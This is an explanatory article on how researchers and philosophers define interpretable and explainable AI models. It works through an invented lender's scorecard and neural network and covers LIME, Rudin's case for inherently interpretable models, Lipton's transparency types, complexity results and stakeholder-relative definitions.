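# Interpretable and explainable AI models: how the two terms are defined, and for whom

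## The words, the models and the people involved

Interpretability and explainability both refer to ways people can understand an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A model is the trained function that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as approval or refusal. Computer scientists design methods to make models interpretable or explainable, philosophers try to define the two words, and lawmakers write regulations that require explanations, but they share no definition of either word. Beisbart and Räz (2022) report in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, that neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic distinction between the two, and many writers treat them as synonyms. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained in 2018 that interpretability has no single meaning. As a starting point, Beisbart and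 Räz roughly define interpretability as the degree to which people understand, or have insight into, machine learning algorithms (programs that derive their rules from data).

That definition leaves open who has to understand, and what they have to understand. So one person can call a model interpretable and another can call it uninterpretable without disagreeing about any fact. Suppose a bank's engineer calls a credit formula interpretable because it fits on one page, and a customer who cannot read formulas calls it uninterpretable. They agree that the formula fits on a page and that the customer cannot read it, and no further information about the formula would settle the matter.

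### Two models that refuse the same loan

An invented lender makes the competing definitions easier to compare. It has two models for the same task. System A is a scorecard. An applicant gets 2 points for every 10,000 of yearly income, loses 3 for every missed payment on earlier debts, and gains 1 for every year in the current job:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \frac{\text{income}}{10{,}000} - 3 \times \text{missed payments} + \text{years in job}$$

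The lender approves at 8 points or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000, two missed payments and three years in the job scores 8 − 6 + 3 = 5, and the lender refuses the loan. The same applicant would score 8 and get the loan with one missed payment instead of two, with an income of 55,000, or with three more years in the job. Anyone who has the scorecard can work out these alternatives by hand.

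System B is a neural network, a model made of layers of small computing units. It takes the scorecard's three figures and 17 others from the applicant's credit file, passes them through two layers of 100 units each, and returns an estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves at 0.5 or more. For the same applicant the network returns 0.38, so the lender refuses again. The network's output doesn't include a reason, so the lender runs a second program, LIME, which lists the few features that mattered most.

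### The developer, the loan officer, the applicant and the auditor

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, deploys, uses or audits a model, or who is affected by its outputs. The invented lender's models have four stakeholders: the developer who built them, the loan officer who enters the application and passes on the result, the applicant, and an outside auditor who checks the lender's decisions.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) makes a finer division into six roles and uses a loan application as one of its scenarios. In its terms, the developer is a creator, the loan officer an operator, the applicant a decision-subject and the auditor an examiner. The other two roles are executors, the senior staff who set the rules that the front desk applies, and data-subjects, the earlier borrowers whose records trained the system. A person's role shapes what they want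 from the model. Creators want to understand it well enough to improve it. Operators need to know that they are entering the right data, and may have to get a further explanation when someone queries the output. Applicants want to know what to change to get a better score, or on what grounds they could challenge a refusal. Tomsett and colleagues note that this can conflict with the lender's interests, because an applicant who understands the system well might game it. For example, a dishonest applicant with a published copy of System A can work out exactly how much to overstate their income.

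But a person's role is a poor guide to what they know. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) warns against conflating the two, because an auditor may want the same case-by-case detail that developers use for debugging while knowing much less about machine learning, and one person may hold several roles. The loan example therefore has to specify what each person knows as well as what they do. The developer knows machine learning but little about lending, and the loan officer knows lending but little about machine learning. The applicant knows neither, though another applicant might be a statistician. The auditor has statistical training but sees only what the lender hands over.

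*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), a study of industry practice, found that builders, "breakers" and consumers of models all work on interpretability. It concluded that what interpretability means depends on a practitioner's role and emerges from negotiation between practitioners. On this evidence, disagreements like the one over the engineer's one-page formula are a normal part of building a model.

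### Why knowing every weight is not enough

Opacity is how hard a model is for a particular person to understand. In 2016, Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, traced it to secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that even experts cannot understand.

Secrecy can make even the simplest model opaque. If the lender keeps System A secret, the applicant has no way to learn that one missed payment made the difference. The loan officer lacks the technical knowledge to understand System B, so giving her the complete code and all the weights would not help. System B's complexity makes it opaque even to the developer, who has the code, the weights and the training to read them but still cannot say why this applicant got 0.38. Publishing the model removes secrecy, and teaching or a plain-language account helps with missing knowledge, but neither helps the developer.

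Someone can know everything about a calculation and still not understand it. Each unit in a network does simple arithmetic. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. System B contains 12,301 weights and constants (2,100 in the first layer, 10,100 in the second, 101 at the output). A training procedure adjusted them repeatedly to reduce the network's errors on past loans, so nobody chose them individually.

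The difficulty lies in how the units combine. Take a single unit that computes

$$h = \max(0,\ I - 2M)$$

where $I$ is income in tens of thousands and $M$ is the number of missed payments. For someone earning 40,000, the first and second missed payments each lower $h$ by 2, and a third lowers it by nothing, since $h$ is already zero. For someone earning 80,000 the third still costs 2. On the scorecard a missed payment has one price, 3 points, for everybody. In this one unit its price already depends on income and on how many payments the person has missed before. System B has 200 units, each in the first layer mixes 20 figures in proportions for which no lender has a name, and each in the second layer mixes the results of the first.

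Beisbart and Räz write that scientists who know all the parameters of a network still do not understand its dynamics, because they cannot easily map the activity of its units to features that people recognise in the data. They also report a narrower idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a computation opaque when it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time. System B fits that description too. At ten seconds per multiplication, the developer would need about 34 hours to work through one application by hand, and would still have no reason for the result of 0.38.

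### How LIME explains a refusal

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining single predictions. LIME is a post hoc explanation method, meaning that people apply it to a finished model to explain its outputs without changing the model. It runs the model on many inputs, records the outputs, and uses them to build a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the original and serves to explain it. LIME is "model-agnostic", meaning that it works on any model, because it never uses the model's weights.

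1. **Perturb the input.** The program makes up variants of the applicant with other incomes, other numbers of missed payments and so on. The documentation of LIME gives 5,000 as the default number for data in tables, such as loan files. For numerical features it describes random draws scaled to the averages and spreads of the training data, so the variants resemble the lender's past customers in general, and many of them lie far from this applicant.
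2. **Query the model.** The program runs every variant through System B and records the probability that comes out.
3. **Weight the samples by closeness.** A variant $z$ at distance $D$ from the applicant $x$ gets the weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With $\sigma = 2$, a variant at distance 1 counts at 0.78 and one at distance 4 at 0.02.
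4. **Fit a line.** The program looks for a linear model, a weighted sum much like the scorecard, that reproduces the network's outputs as well as possible on the variants that count.
5. **Report the features.** The weights in that sum, largest first, are the explanation.

In the fourth step "as well as possible" has an exact meaning. Let $f$ be the network and $g$ the surrogate, and let $z'$ be the variant $z$ recoded as a row of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the variant falls in the same band as the applicant (by default the software cuts each numerical feature into four bands at the quartiles of the training data). The misfit is

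$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

and LIME seeks the $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$, where $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ features, which amounts to a cap on the length of the list. Solving this exactly is intractable, so their algorithm first selects $K$ features and then fits the weights.

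An invented report for the refused applicant might read: more than one missed payment, −0.21; income between 32,000 and 45,000, −0.06; between two and six years in the job, +0.03. The first entry means that, near this applicant, the line's output is 0.21 lower for people with more than one missed payment than for people with one or none who are otherwise in the same bands. It is only a guess that one missed payment fewer would have been enough, even though adding 0.21 to 0.38 gives 0.59. The 0.21 lumps one missed payment together with none, and it describes the line rather than the network. That kind of inference is safe on the scorecard, but here the loan officer has to put the altered application through System B to find out.

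The quality of the guess depends on the surrogate's fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match those of the model it explains. The software returns one measure of fidelity, $R^2$, which is roughly the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the line reproduces, with 1 for a perfect fit. An explanation is local when it concerns one output or a small range of inputs, and global when it concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. LIME is designed only for local fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because a feature that matters a great deal around one applicant may hardly matter elsewhere. They also concede that there may be no faithful line if the network's outputs curve sharply even near the applicant. A more flexible surrogate would follow the curve better but be harder to read. The researchers note that readers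 vary in how much they can take in. Machine learning practitioners may manage a small Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities), while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

The random draws in the first step are another source of doubt, because two runs on the same applicant use different variants and can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this noise, because distant variants count for little. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes that the uncertainty is small enough to overlook. The objection has force, because down-weighting distant variants does not reduce the randomness in which nearby ones are drawn.

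Even so, a rough local explanation can expose a bad model. The LIME paper describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on texts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training texts, 99% of them in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this. The developer of System B could catch a similar fault, such as a network relying on the application's reference number.

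### What needs explaining, and to whom

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the thing that explains it the explanans. For System A, the explanandum may be the refusal, and the explanans is the sum 8 − 6 + 3 = 5 and the threshold of 8. For System B, the explanandum is the output 0.38, and LIME gives three weighted features as the explanans. The four stakeholders may have different explananda. The developer may ask how the network behaves over all applications, and the auditor whether it treats two groups of applicants differently. The applicant may want to know what justifies the refusal. Beisbart and Räz distinguish this justification from a scientific explanation of how the output came about, but add that giving the reasons also requires some explanation of the decision.

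The main definitions of "interpretable" and "explainable" differ over who has to understand what. On a view common in computer science, a model is interpretable when it is simple enough to inspect, as System A is, and explainable when a post hoc method accounts for its outputs, as LIME does for System B. On another view, a model is interpretable for a given stakeholder when that stakeholder can understand it well enough. Adrian Erasmus and colleagues hold that the outputs of neural networks already have explanations, and that interpreting means making such an explanation more understandable by relating it to a second one. In requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that settles what a system has to do, a system's explainability is defined relative to an audience, an aspect of the system and a context. Beisbart and Räz find it more natural to treat interpretability and explainability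 as the same thing and to define both in terms of understanding. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the goals people pursue under the name of interpretability can be stated without that concept, and should be pursued without it.

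## Interpretable means simple enough to inspect; explainable means explained afterwards

In the most common machine learning usage, System A is interpretable because it is simple enough to inspect, while System B is at best explainable, using a post hoc method such as LIME. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin popularised the distinction by arguing that lenders, courts and hospitals should choose models like System A.

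Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model as interpretable if its designers have constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. A designer might cap the number of features, or require that the estimated risk never falls as missed payments rise. Simplicity is only one such constraint. For data in tables she often recommends using few features, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A cap on the number of pixels would make no sense for photographs, and she doubts that any single definition could cover every field. The explanations she criticises are second models meant to reproduce most of the behaviour of a black box, which is a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret.

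### Why Rudin would replace the network

Rudin's first objection to explaining System B is that the explanation cannot be completely faithful to the network. If a surrogate reproduced everything the network computes, the lender could use the surrogate instead. A simpler surrogate must therefore misrepresent the network in some cases. If it agrees with the network on 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the network's output for the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group they are in. Even when the outputs match, the surrogate may reach them from different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has seen, so a surrogate could match the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race, even though the model never uses race.

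This argument works against surrogates, but some explanations of a black box are exactly true. Suppose the loan officer reruns the refused application with one missed payment instead of two, and System B returns 0.55. Then "you would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment" is correct, and the lender can say so without replacing the network. Rudin replies that there are usually several such changes and that the lender does not know which would be easiest for this applicant. The officer also still cannot tell how much a fact outside the file should change the estimate.

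The more entries a model needs, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions, needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake ($1 - 0.99^{130}$).

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off, which matters to a lender who would choose the network if it were much more accurate. Her best evidence comes from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest using about 10,000 applications from homeowners for credit secured on their homes. Each application had 23 features, and entrants had to predict whether the applicant would fall 90 days behind on payments at least once in 24 months. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards.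 Her team instead submitted a model that needed no separate explanation, and it won the contest's recognition award.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, set out how this model works. It cuts each feature at a few thresholds and gives points for each one. An applicant whose "external risk estimate" is 33, for example, falls below all the thresholds for that feature and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points. The designers sorted the features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history, and each group yields its own estimate of the risk of default:

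$$r_k = \sigma\Bigl(b_k + \sum_{p \in \text{group } k} f_p(x_p)\Bigr), \qquad r = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k r_k\Bigr)$$

Here $f_p(x_p)$ is the number of points for feature $p$, the $b$'s are constants, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The training procedure keeps every $\alpha_k$ at zero or above, so a higher risk in one group can never lower the final risk $r$. The model is formally a small neural network in which every unit has a name.

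On applications held back from training, the model was right 73.8% of the time. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, reached 73.2%, and the best ordinary neural network 73.1%. About half the applicants defaulted, so guessing would be right roughly 50% of the time. Results varied by about two percentage points from one test to the next, so the ranking of the top models means little. The features given to the other models had also already been cut at the thresholds. With the raw figures, the neural networks reached only 67.4% to 69.9%, which suggests that careful data preparation mattered more than the choice of model. Chen and colleagues also trained the competing models themselves, and Rudin warns that machine learning researchers have an incentive to tune competing methods poorly. The figures support only the modest conclusion that the inspectable model was not noticeably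 less accurate on this dataset.

Rudin's comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence on this point. The CORELS program used data on defendants in Florida to produce a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports a mean accuracy of 66.5% for such lists, against 66.0% for COMPAS. But Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. So COMPAS, with its secret method and 130 questions, was no more accurate than short rule lists in Florida, but this is little evidence of how such a list would compare with a complicated learned model.

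Her general reason for expecting good simple models is that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. If this set of models, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. She presents this as a hypothesis and grants that deep networks have brought major gains on images. For high-stakes decisions, she suggests banning the deployment of a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. Under that rule, the invented lender would have to build an additive model from System B's 20 features and compare it with the network before using the network to refuse anyone.

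### Three ways for a model to be transparent

"Simple enough to inspect" can apply to more than the model as a whole. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency of the whole model (simulatability), of its parts (decomposability) and of the procedure that trained it (algorithmic transparency).

A model is simulatable when a person can take an input and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. This takes a few seconds for System A and about 34 hours for System B. What counts as reasonable is a matter of opinion, but 34 hours is too long for any loan officer. Lipton adds that a model can be large even when one output takes little work to compute. A decision tree that asks every applicant 20 yes/no questions, each chosen based on the previous answers, may have $2^{20}$ or 1,048,576 endpoints. An applicant can follow their own path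 in a minute, but nobody could understand the whole tree by reading it.

In a decomposable model, each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In System A, the 3 is how much a missed payment counts. System B's inputs have meanings because they come from a credit file, but its weights and internal sums do not. The FICO model is more decomposable than simulatable. Hardly anyone could hold all its thresholds in mind, but each group of features produces a risk that a loan officer can read separately.

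Lipton warns against interpreting a weight without considering the model's other features. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency, because the people most at risk are often the ones who get vaccinated. The 3 points that System A gives a missed payment may be just as sensitive to the choice of features. If the lender added a feature for recent unemployment, which causes many missed payments, the best weight for a missed payment might fall to 1 point.

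Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a standard linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. System A has this kind of transparency if the lender fitted it that way. If a manager picked the points by judgement, the term doesn't apply, because no training algorithm was used. Nobody can give a comparable guarantee for System B, and training it again from a different random start would normally produce different weights.

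Later authors have changed these terms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, nests them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That is false under Lipton's definitions. For example, a three-line scorecard whose inputs are "variable 7", "variable 12" and "variable 19" is easy to work through, but its parts mean nothing to the reader. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three names but uses "algorithmic transparency" for a fully open mathematical process from input to output. System B would pass that test for its developer, who can see every step of the arithmetic, but it fails Lipton's test.

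### Interpretability as the cost of answering questions

Lipton's definitions depend on what a person finds reasonable or intuitive. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tried to remove that dependence in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They asked how much computation it takes to answer particular questions about one output of a model, and whether those amounts match the common belief that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks.

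Their framework covers models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. As an invented example, take a lender that approves when

$$3a + 2b + 2c + d \ge 6$$

where each letter is 1 for yes and 0 for no: no missed payments ($a$), income above 50,000 ($b$), more than five years in the job ($c$), owns a home ($d$). An applicant with a missed payment, a high income, a new job and a house scores 2 + 1 = 3, and the lender refuses. Barceló and colleagues consider four questions:

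- **What is the smallest change that would flip the output?** Here one change is enough, since a clean payment record would bring the score to 6.
- **What is the smallest set of facts that settles the output whatever the others are?** The missed payment alone does it, because the other three features add up to at most 5.
- **Does a proposed set of facts settle the output?** The new job, for example, does not, since someone with a new job can still score 6.
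- **With some features fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval?** With a clean record, four of the eight do.

With four features anyone can find the answers by trial. The theory asks how the work grows as models get larger. A class of models $C_1$ counts as strictly more interpretable than $C_2$ for a question when answering it for $C_1$ belongs to an easier complexity class than answering it for $C_2$. Besides linear models and neural networks, Barceló and colleagues studied a kind of decision diagram, a flowchart of yes/no questions that never asks the same question twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case. They proved the following results:

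| Question about one output | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips it | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that settles it | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Whether a given set settles it | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Number of approved combinations | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

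"Polynomial" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists treat as efficient. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one, and most experts believe that no fast method exists. The same is true of finding counterexamples for a coNP-complete problem. Problems complete for $\Sigma_2^p$ are even harder under standard assumptions, and #P is the counterpart of NP for counting solutions.

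The first three questions take little computation to answer for linear models, because each feature shifts the output in one direction by a fixed amount. To find the smallest change that would alter the output, a program ranks the features by how strongly they support the present output, then flips them in that order until the output changes. In a decision diagram, the program starts at the endpoints and works back to the diagram's first question, recording at each step the fewest answers that would have to change. There is no such shortcut for neural networks in general, because a network can encode any logical formula, including ones that are very hard to solve.

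These results mostly fit the common ranking, since the computations are never easier for neural networks than for the other two, but there are two exceptions. First, finding the smallest set of facts that determines an output is hard even for decision trees, which many people regard as the standard example of an interpretable system. The answers along the applicant's path through the tree do determine the output, but some may be unnecessary. Second, counting is as hard for linear models as for neural networks. This matters less for a scorecard like System A, because Barceló and colleagues also show that counting is easy when the weights are small whole numbers, and that good approximations are easy to compute for any linear model.

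The support for the belief that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones is weaker. The standard complexity classes show no difference, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification and, assuming its levels are distinct, prove that a restricted kind of network is more interpretable with 6 layers than with 36 for the smallest-change question. They don't prove that each added layer makes a network less interpretable.

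The method measures how a computer's worst-case effort grows with the size of the model, which can differ greatly from how well a person understands one model. If System B's 20 inputs were all yes/no answers, there would be only 1,048,576 possible applications. A laptop could run the network on all of them in well under a minute and then answer all four questions exactly, but the developer would understand the network no better. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition, and they point out that their ranking depends on which questions one picks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) later applied the same approach to combinations of models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applied it to additive models.

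A set of facts that provably settles a black box's output is a correct explanation, which contradicts the claim in Rudin's argument that all explanations of black boxes must be wrong. For large networks, though, such explanations may take too much computation to find, which is one reason people use approximations like LIME.

### Can a simple model still be hard to follow?

Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable in themselves. At ten seconds per multiplication, a linear model with 500 features takes about 83 minutes to work through, while a network with three inputs and two units takes about 80 seconds. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) adds that a very simple one-layer network is equivalent to a linear regression, so a model's family doesn't determine whether it is interpretable.

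Rudin can accept all of this, because she asks designers to limit the size of the particular model as well as choose its family. CORELS, for example, looks for the rule list that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule is added to the list only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. A large model's decisions can sometimes have short explanations too. Rudin describes a lender that refuses any applicant who meets one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades". The full list would fill pages, but the one condition that an applicant meets is a complete and exact reason for the refusal, and the applicant can follow it without understanding the model.

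A harder problem is that "simple" covers several different advantages. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks why linear models and decision trees, which everyone calls interpretable, deserve the name. Räz finds that they are interpretable in different ways, though what makes a particular model interpretable can be stated clearly. In a linear model, the reader can look at one feature and ignore the others, since each missed payment lowers the score by 3 points whatever the income. In a tree, the effect of one feature may depend on all the earlier answers, but the reader has to follow only one path. So a large tree can be worse than a linear model for someone who wants to know how missed payments affect scores in general, but better for an applicant who wants to know why they were refused.

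Medicine is a difficult case for interpretable models because many medical tasks involve images. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, defends interpretable models in clinics but doubts that regressions and decision trees can replace deep networks where those perform extremely well. He is more hopeful about hybrids, which combine a deep network with parts that a clinician can read. His main example is a network that examines breast scans by comparing regions of the image with typical cases marked by radiologists. The radiologists scored 0.91 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the network scored roughly 0.07 lower. Grote considers it unclear how the network compares with an unconstrained one, and therefore whether the readable part reduces accuracy.

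Hybrids also blur Rudin's distinction. The network for breast scans uses a component in its last layers to highlight the regions it compares. Grote asks whether adding a similar component to a finished network instead would change how faithful the explanation is. Rudin would answer that the comparisons in the built-in version determine the output, whereas a component added afterwards only describes it. The difference is in how the explanation relates to the computation, and when the component was added is only a rough sign of it.

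Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that people should stop treating interpretability and explainability as substitutes. A readable model's formula does not show which past cases influenced it most, or what kind of data it came from, since very different datasets can produce the same formula. It also does not show whether the model is fair. An auditor can see that System A does not use ethnicity, but has to look at real applicants to find out whether missed payments or years in the job act as a stand-in for it. Explanation methods can supply some of this missing information, and when the model is readable, anyone can check the explanation against the formula.

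The FICO contest entry already worked this way. Chen and colleagues gave its users similar past cases and short rules along with the full calculation. One rule showed that all 700 earlier applicants who met the same conditions had also received a high-risk prediction. The researchers call such rules summaries, because they describe a pattern in the outputs without reproducing the calculation behind them. This seems the right way to combine the two, since a user who doubts a summary can inspect the calculation, while a user of System B would have only the summary.

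### Interpretability as reverse-engineering

A newer usage does not require a model to be simple. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer a trained network. They try to identify what its units represent and to find circuits, which are groups of connected units that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. In this sense, a network of any size is interpretable to the extent that researchers succeed.

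The proofs of Barceló and colleagues contain a miniature version of what these researchers hope to find. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1. Then

$$\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

is 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. A unit with these weights computes "and". If $x_1$ stands for a recent missed payment and $x_2$ for a low income, the unit picks out applicants with both, and someone who finds it can replace three numbers with a phrase. The units in System B are much harder to read, because their weights are not round numbers and each unit mixes many features.

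This kind of work is post hoc because it starts from a finished network, but it tries to describe the network's actual calculation, which Rudin finds missing in surrogates. LIME, for example, builds its surrogate without using the network's weights. A researcher who thinks a certain circuit lowers the scores of people with missed payments and low incomes can switch that circuit off, rerun the refused application and see whether its score rises from 0.38.

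Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such properties to define the field. By their definition, its explanations are about the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace how one step causes the next, and can be refuted by experiment. LIME's list of weighted features would not qualify, because the weights belong to the surrogate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the approach makes sense because networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

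If so, there may be more than one to extract. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and different interpretations that fitted the same circuit. So a circuit that passes its tests may not be the only correct account of the network. Federico Adolfi and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed the search for circuits much as Barceló and colleagues had analysed questions about outputs, and found many versions of it computationally intractable.

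Having several explanations matters less if the purpose is practical. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of online essays, Stephen Casper defines interpretability as any method that helps people describe or predict something new about a system, and he judges methods by whether engineers can use them to find and fix faults. His definition includes methods that examine the inside of a network and methods that use only its outputs. LIME therefore succeeds if it leads the developer to discover that System B relies on application numbers, while even a fully accurate circuit diagram fails if it helps nobody predict or repair anything.

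## Interpretable means understandable to a given stakeholder

Casper judges interpretability by what engineers can do with the results. The philosopher Will Fleisher wants a definition that also covers the people who deploy a model and the people it affects. In 2022 he proposed defining "interpretable", "transparent" and "explainable" in terms of a particular stakeholder's understanding. On this view, the question "Is System A interpretable?" is incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

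### Fleisher's three definitions

Each definition gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient:

- A model is *interpretable* for a stakeholder if and only if that stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree.
- A model is *transparent* to a stakeholder under exactly the same condition.
- A model is *explainable* to a stakeholder if and only if it comes with an explanation method whose output provides an explanation, and this explanation puts the stakeholder in a position to understand why the system decided as it did.

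By an explanation method Fleisher means a post hoc one, such as LIME.

The definitions depend on what "understand" means. Fleisher analyses understanding-why, which is grasping why something is so, for example why the lender refused a loan. A person understands why $P$ if they grasp an explanation $E$ of $P$, where $E$ consists of information about causal patterns relevant to $P$. To grasp $E$, the person has to accept it and be able to exploit and manipulate its information. Fleisher offers this only as a sufficient condition, so there may be other ways to understand.

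He takes the term "causal pattern" from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, who builds on James Woodward's theory of causation. In Woodward's theory, $X$ is a cause of $Y$ if changing $X$ alone, as an experimenter would, changes $Y$ across a range of circumstances. A causal pattern is a regularity of this kind, and it may have exceptions.

On the scorecard, each missed payment subtracts 3 points, whatever the applicant's income, and each extra 5,000 in income adds 1 point. Suppose a friend tells the refused applicant that an income of 55,000 would have been enough, and the applicant considers moving to a job that pays 60,000. The move would reset their years in the job to zero, so their score would be 12 − 6 + 0 = 6, and the lender would refuse again. An applicant who understands the explanation can predict this and work out that a new job would have to pay 70,000, while one who has accepted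 the explanation but can only repeat "my income was too low" can't use it this way.

Fleisher adds that understanding comes in degrees. A climate modeler understands better than a layperson why wildfires have become more frequent, but she can still give the layperson some genuine understanding by pointing to temperature and drought. So an applicant can have some understanding of System B without understanding it as well as its developer does.

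### Páez's shift from explanation to understanding

The idea is older than Fleisher's paper. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), the philosopher Andrés Páez argued that people trying to explain models have no well-defined goal until they say what it means to understand a model. He wanted researchers to study understanding directly, including the psychology of the people who are supposed to understand.

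One of his reasons is that philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true, and he doubts anyone can meet this requirement for a deep network. But understanding seems compatible with some falsehood. Passengers understand a subway better from a map that distorts distances and the course of the tunnels, provided the lines, stations and interchanges are right.

Páez also thinks the audience matters more in explainable AI than in science. A physics student can become a physicist and master the best explanations in the field, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist. He complains that many AI researchers nevertheless build explanatory models for themselves. Even a good explanation of an accurate model may not lead people to trust the model, because trust also depends on their goals and how much risk they will accept.

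Páez and Fleisher differ over the word "explanation". Páez argues that understanding doesn't have to come from traditional explanations, since people also learn from examples, analogies, diagrams and tinkering. Páez later suggested, in *Axe the X in XAI*, calling the whole field "understandable AI". Fleisher keeps the word but, following Potochnik, treats an explanation as an act of communication that gives a particular audience information about causal patterns.

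This affects which methods count. Suppose System B comes with a program that shows the applicant three past borrowers with similar files whom the lender also refused. Páez counts similar past cases among the devices that help people understand a decision. Under Fleisher's definition, these cases make System B explainable only if they convey something about what produced the result. Three similar refusals convey little about that, and three approved borrowers who differ from the applicant only in their missed payments would convey more.

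### What Fleisher gains from the definitions

Burrell traces opacity to secrecy, lack of technical knowledge and complexity. Fleisher treats all three as the same problem, because in each case some stakeholder is not in a position to understand the model. On this view, if System A is secret, the lender can make it interpretable for the applicant by posting it on a website, without changing any of its numbers. Burrell's distinctions are still needed, because each source of opacity requires its own remedy.

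Fleisher's definition also makes "transparent" a synonym of "interpretable". He notes that people use "transparent" for the absence of opacity, for models that are interpretable without a post hoc method, and, perhaps most often, for systems whose code and development process are open to the public. His definition removes one source of confusion but gives up a useful word. A lender that publishes all 12,301 weights and constants of System B has not made the network transparent in Fleisher's sense, so people who adopt his definitions will need to call such a model "open" or "published".

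A clearer benefit of the definitions is that they let the answer depend on who is asking. The engineer and the customer can disagree about whether the one-page credit formula is interpretable and both be right, if each means "interpretable to me". The bank still has to decide whose understanding it should care about, which no definition of "interpretable" could settle.

Fleisher also hopes that theories of understanding will guide the evaluation of methods. For example, many philosophers hold that understanding requires coherence, so he suggests that a method's output should make people's beliefs about a black box more coherent. Coherence is a risky standard on its own, and is only worth having if the output is also reasonably accurate. If a loan officer already distrusts people who change jobs often, a report that attributes a rejection to a short time in the job will fit well with her other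 beliefs, even if the network ignored that figure.

The last benefit concerns the justification that lenders owe to the people they refuse. Like Beisbart and Räz, Fleisher thinks that justifying a decision depends on explaining how the output came about. If the lender tells an applicant that their low income suggested a risk of default, income must be what drove the decision, and the applicant must be able to understand the explanation. An explanation can also reveal that no good justification exists. If System B marked the applicant down because of the reference number on the form, accurately reporting this would give the applicant grounds for a complaint.

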